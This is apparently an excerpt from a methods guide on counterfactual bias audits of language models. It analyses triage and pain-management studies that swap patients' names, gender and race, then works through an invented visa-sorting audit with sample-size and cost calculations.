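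The papers also differ on whether to combine results. *Compared to What?* estimates an average effect over the versions of an edit, while Tonneau and colleagues want the range across cues instead of one pooled figure. If a name lowers a group's approval rate by 4 points and a dialect raises it by 4, the average is zero even though both cues have an effect. An average makes sense for a specified mix of cues, such as the mix in a company's real applications, but the auditor should still report each cue's result.

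Controls need adequate samples too. Kong compared name swaps with invented strings using five pairs of each. The difference between their function-to-content ratios was −0.20, with an interval from −0.57 to +0.13. This interval is too wide to show whether names have a distinctive pattern.

### What each claim needs

| Claim | Evidence needed | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| This edit changed the output | Repeated runs of both prompts, on the same model version and server | Whether a paraphrase or another name would do the same |
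| This cue has a systematic effect | Many entities and prompts, a signed average with a clustered interval, paraphrases and within-group swaps, and confirmation on new material | Which of the things the cue conveys caused the effect |
| The inferred group has an effect | Similar effects from different kinds of cue, evidence that the model infers the group from them, and an effect that remains when the prompt states other facts the cues suggest | Whether the model should respond to the group |
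| The model treats people unfairly in use | A reason why the answer should not differ, tests of the system as deployed, a realistic mix of people and cases, and evidence about final decisions | Whether the result holds after an update or in another setting |

An auditor can support the last claim without proving the one above it, because a model that mishandles rare names can harm a group without inferring who belongs to it.

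### A triage audit with separate name and gender swaps

In *EQUITRIAGE*, Young and Matthews (2026) tested how five models rate the urgency of emergency patients. They took 9,346 records from a Boston hospital and made a female and a male version of each. In one pair, Keisha, a 59-year-old woman with abdominal pain, becomes DeShawn, a 59-year-old man with the same pain and vital signs. Each new name came from the same racial group as the old one. The models rated every patient from 1 (needs resuscitation) to 5 (not urgent) at temperature zero.

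Young and Matthews decided in advance to treat a flip rate above 5 percent as more than random variation, and every model exceeded that rate. They also divided the number of flips in which the woman got the less urgent rating by the number in which the man did. Combining their flip rates and ratios gives the net disadvantage to women, as a share of all pairs.

| Model | Flip rate | Flips against women per flip against men | Net disadvantage to women | Flip rate without name, age or gender |
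|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 2.15 | +4.4 points | 11.9% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 11.7% | 1.34 | +1.7 points | 0.5% |
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 9.9% | 1.11 | +0.5 points | 4.8% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 12.7% | 0.92 | −0.5 points | 13.5% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 43.8% | 0.92 | −1.8 points | 63.5% |

Nemotron's net disadvantage to men is about as large as Gemini's to women, even though its ratio is close to 1 and Young and Matthews call the asymmetry small. The net disadvantage is this large because the model changes its answer so often.

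The last column comes from a test of whether hiding patients' identities reduces bias. Young and Matthews conclude that it doesn't reduce DeepSeek's flip rate and raises Nemotron's. But removing the name, age and gender should make the two versions of a patient's prompt identical, so any remaining flips are variation between runs. This makes the column an unintended check on noise, though an imperfect one, because a model may be less consistent when it doesn't know the patient's age.

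The flip rates for DeepSeek, Mistral and Nemotron are therefore not evidence that these models are sensitive to gender. DeepSeek's signed effect is much stronger evidence. Random flips should split evenly, as DeepSeek's did when the prompts contained no gender (a ratio of 1.00). After the gender swap, however, its flips went against women twice as often as against men.

Young and Matthews tested two models with the gender and the name changed separately to find out which part of the edit was responsible. For DeepSeek, changing only the gender gave a ratio of 1.57, a net disadvantage to women of 2.4 points. Changing only the name, to another from the same gender and race, flipped 9.9 percent of answers but gave a ratio of 1.02. This within-group swap supports the same conclusion as the blinded prompts, that most flips have nothing to do with gender but the imbalance between them does.

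The two partial swaps don't add up to the full one. Replacing Keisha with Aaliyah leaves out the effect of replacing a woman's name with a man's, which could account for some of the remaining 2 points. The odd combination in the gender-only version, which describes Keisha as male, could also account for some of them.

The results for Gemini are harder to interpret. The full swap changed 11.7 percent of its answers, but the gender-only swap changed 19.2 percent and the name-only swap 18.5 percent. Young and Matthews suggest that the model's answers are more stable when the name and gender match. A simpler explanation is that the original prompts ran on one hosting service and the partial swaps on another. Young and Matthews don't mention rerunning the originals on the second service. Their rerun check, in which only 2 of 499 answers changed, used the second service both times, so it could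 not detect a difference between the two.

In another condition, Young and Matthews removed the name and gender but kept the age. DeepSeek's ratio was 1.25, compared with 1.00 when they removed the age too, and they conclude that age accounts for part of the bias. The comparison doesn't support that conclusion. The 1.25 comes from comparing prompts that omit gender with originals that state it, while the 1.00 comes from comparing two identical prompts, which should give about that figure however age affects the model's output.

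DeepSeek's largest imbalance was for chest pain, with 91 flips against women and 10 against men. Young and Matthews had predicted a large gap there, which makes chance an unlikely explanation. But men and women of the same age can have different risks of a heart attack, so clinicians would need to judge whether the two versions deserve the same rating. The audit excluded only conditions specific to one sex, such as pregnancy and prostate problems.

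Hospital admission rates can't show whether the shift was medically justified. Among patients DeepSeek rated the same, the rates for men and women differed by at most 1.3 percentage points, but a net shift in about 4 percent of pairs is too small to change those rates much.

### The pain-management audit

In November 2026, Young and Matthews tested models from the GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama, DeepSeek and Qwen families and several others. Their first study gave four small open models six cases, including a kidney stone and a broken thigh bone. Each case appeared with eight patients, covering four races and two sexes, and the White man served as the reference. The prompt either stated the patient's race and sex or gave only a name, with two names per group.

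The second study covered 24 configurations of 17 models. It repeated the six cases and added the 50 from Q-Pain, with ten names per group, and it used the case as its unit of analysis. The combined data contain 58,080 answers.

On the Q-Pain cases, 237 of 238 differences in pain ratings were equivalent to zero within a quarter point on a 0-to-10 scale. The estimates for opioid decisions were less precise, and the data could rule out only differences larger than about 16 percentage points on the Q-Pain cases and about 20 points in the first study.

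Six differences remained significant after correction within a single configuration, but none did after correction across the whole study. All six favoured Black patients. For example, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with reasoning on offered opioids to Black men 10 percentage points more often than to White men.

An audit needs several names because its result can depend on which one it uses. Google's Gemma 3 rated the pain of every other group slightly higher than that of White men, but the average difference was 0.133 points when the White man was named Greg Baker and only 0.010 when he was named Todd Walsh. An audit that used only Greg Baker as the reference would have appeared to find a bias against White men. Young and Matthews didn't formally test whether the results for the two names differed, and they describe the name-based explanation as a hypothesis.

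An audit can also miss a bias if the prompt includes an answer the model can copy. In a pilot, the cases included the patient's own pain rating, and the models repeated that number in 61 to 100 percent of answers, so an audit with those prompts would have found no difference between groups. Young and Matthews removed the rating, but Llama 3.2 3B still gave every patient the same score within each of the six cases. A positive control, such as slightly worsening the symptoms, would have shown whether those scores could change.

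Six cases were also too few for the second study's tests. Their smallest possible p-value is 0.031, and the strictest threshold for seven comparisons is 0.007, so no difference could have been significant after correction. Only the Q-Pain cases could have produced a significant result.

| Protocol step | Triage audit | Pain audit |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Estimand | Partly: the main swap combines name and gender | Yes: each patient against a White man, separately for labels and names |
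| 2. Reason for equal answers | Partly: excludes sex-linked conditions only | Partly: identical symptoms, but no clinician reviewed the six new cases |
| 3. Several entities and cues | Many names, but the gender label is always present | Yes, though with only two names per group in the first study |
| 4. What the model infers | Not tested | Not tested |
| 5. Roles and order | Not needed for roles: one patient per prompt | Not needed for roles: one patient per prompt |
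| 6. Controls | Reruns for one model, within-group swaps for two | Reruns for every configuration, no paraphrases or positive control |
| 7. Tests fixed in advance | Mostly: one of four hypotheses changed after a pilot | No |
| 8. Signed effects, clustered intervals | Signed, but not clustered by name | Signed and clustered by case in the second study, but not by name |
| 9. Confirmation | No | Partly: the second study used new cases, names and models |

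Both audits can support claims about the effect of a cue. Swapping gender shifts DeepSeek's outputs in one direction, while the within-group swap does not, though testing new patients and names would strengthen this finding. The pain audit provides good evidence that any average effect on pain ratings was small in its prompts. Neither audit shows how real patients would fare, because a nurse sees a patient's appearance and behaviour as well as a short description.

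### An invented visa audit

Suppose an immigration office wants a model to sort tourist visa applications into "fast track" and "full check". Under the office's rules, the sorting depends on savings, a return ticket, employment and complete documents. The same rules apply to citizens of 80 countries, 40 in Africa and 40 in Europe, and citizenship must not affect the sorting. An auditor wants to know whether it affects the model's sorting.

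The estimand is the difference in the fast-track rate between African and European citizens when only the citizenship field changes. The auditor makes every applicant a resident of Singapore with a job and bank account there, because otherwise the address, employer and currency would also have to change to keep the files plausible. The result therefore may not apply to people who live in their country of citizenship.

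The office decides that a gap of 5 percentage points would matter. The auditor then plans the following runs.

| Part of the audit | Design | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Main comparison | 100 files × 40 citizenships × 2 runs | 8,000 |
| Second cue | 50 files × 40 citizenships × 2 runs, with citizenship in a cover letter instead of the form | 4,000 |
| Paraphrases | 100 slightly reworded files × 10 citizenships × 2 runs | 2,000 |
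| Positive control | 100 files with too little savings × 10 citizenships × 1 run | 1,000 |
| Inferences | 25 files × 40 citizenships × 4 questions, such as how often the applicant has travelled | 4,000 |
| Confirmation | 100 new files × the other 40 citizenships × 2 runs | 8,000 |
| **Total** | | **27,000** |

The main comparison and the confirmation each use 20 African and 20 European citizenships. The main comparison also provides two controls without extra runs. Differences between the two runs of each prompt measure random variation, and comparisons between citizenships within Africa or within Europe serve as the within-group swaps.

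Suppose fast-track rates vary between countries on the same continent with a standard deviation of 3 points, the gap between continents varies between files by 8 points, and single answers vary by 50 points, the maximum for a yes-or-no outcome. By the variance formula for names and templates, the standard error is

√(2 × 3²/20 + 8²/100 + 2 × 50²/(20 × 100 × 2)) = √(0.90 + 0.64 + 1.25) = 1.67 points.

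The smallest gap the audit can reliably detect is 2.8 times this, or 4.7 points, which is just under the office's limit. These standard deviations are guesses, so the auditor should check them in a small pilot that doesn't count towards the result.

| Gap, African minus European | 95% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| −8 points, and similar in the confirmation | −11.3 to −4.7 | The citizenship field lowers African applicants' chances, which breaks the office's rules |
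| −8 points, but about 0 in the confirmation | −11.3 to −4.7 | The first result may depend on the chosen files or countries, so the office needs a larger test |
| −3 points | −6.3 to +0.3 | Undecided: the gap could be zero or more than 5 points |
| −0.5 points | −3.8 to +2.8 | An average gap of 5 points in either direction is unlikely |

The controls could change these conclusions. If the model sends applicants with too little savings to the fast track, it isn't applying the rules, and a gap near zero isn't reassuring. If the gap disappears in the reworded files, the gap depends on the original wording. If 20 percent of answers change when an African citizenship is swapped for a European one, but 20 percent also change when the same file is run again, the model is unreliable but doesn't necessarily favour either continent.

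Suppose the model also infers that African applicants have travelled less. The auditor could state the same travel history in every file and repeat the main comparison. If the gap closes, the office can ask applicants for their travel history instead of relying on the model's inference. The original system would still have treated applicants unequally under the office's own rules.

To claim that the model treats visitors unfairly in use, the office would need to test applications in the proportions it receives, with the full prompt and documents that its system supplies. It would also have to check whether officers correct the model. If every "full check" applicant gets a visa a day later, the harm is much smaller than if most of them are refused.

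### Cost and closed models

Model access is a small part of the cost. Young and Matthews paid $14.68 for about 37,000 answers from commercial services, including $2.98 for 3,120 answers from Claude Haiku 4.5. At the Haiku rate, the visa audit would cost about $26. Longer files or a more expensive model could raise this to hundreds of dollars or more. People's time would probably cost more. Checking the 200 files alone would take a combined 67 hours if two officers each spent ten minutes per file.

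Closed models can require more queries, because an auditor who can't see token probabilities has to estimate them from repeated answers. Some services also rule out coupled runs because they don't let the auditor fix the random seed, as Young and Matthews found with Claude Haiku 4.5.

The server can affect results as much as the model does. Gemma 3 recommended the high opioid dose about 25 percentage points more often through a commercial service than on Young and Matthews' own computer. The two copies differed in numerical precision, software and prompt format, so the cause is unclear. For their other commercial tests, Young and Matthews tied each model to one provider and blocked automatic switching. Another proposal is to mix the original and swapped prompts in random order, so that an update partway through the audit affects both equally. This would have prevented the problem with Gemini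 in the triage audit.

### When a cheap audit is enough

A company that updates its model every few weeks can't run the full protocol each time. Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026) describe an automated alternative in *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*. Most of them work for ManpowerGroup, a staffing company with an interest in the results of such audits. In their method, language models write neutral résumés and then add cues to traits such as gender, age or disability. A ranking model compares each résumé with a job description, and a program marks the results as "pass", "investigate" or "fail".

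The design includes unqualified candidates as a control, so it can detect cues that wrongly promote someone as well as cues that wrongly hold someone back. Its second control is a neutral version of each résumé. In an example with 100 candidates, even the neutral version produced a borderline result, so a similar result for a demographic cue would be weak evidence of bias.

A small audit is enough when a warning leads only to further testing. It can also disprove an absolute claim. If a company says that names never affect its model's answers, one pair of prompts that reliably get different answers over many reruns disproves this.

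Passing a small audit means much less. A visa test with 20 files, ten citizenships and two runs would need only 400 answers, but under the same assumptions its standard error would be 5.6 points. It could reliably detect only gaps of about 16 points or more, which is over three times the office's limit.
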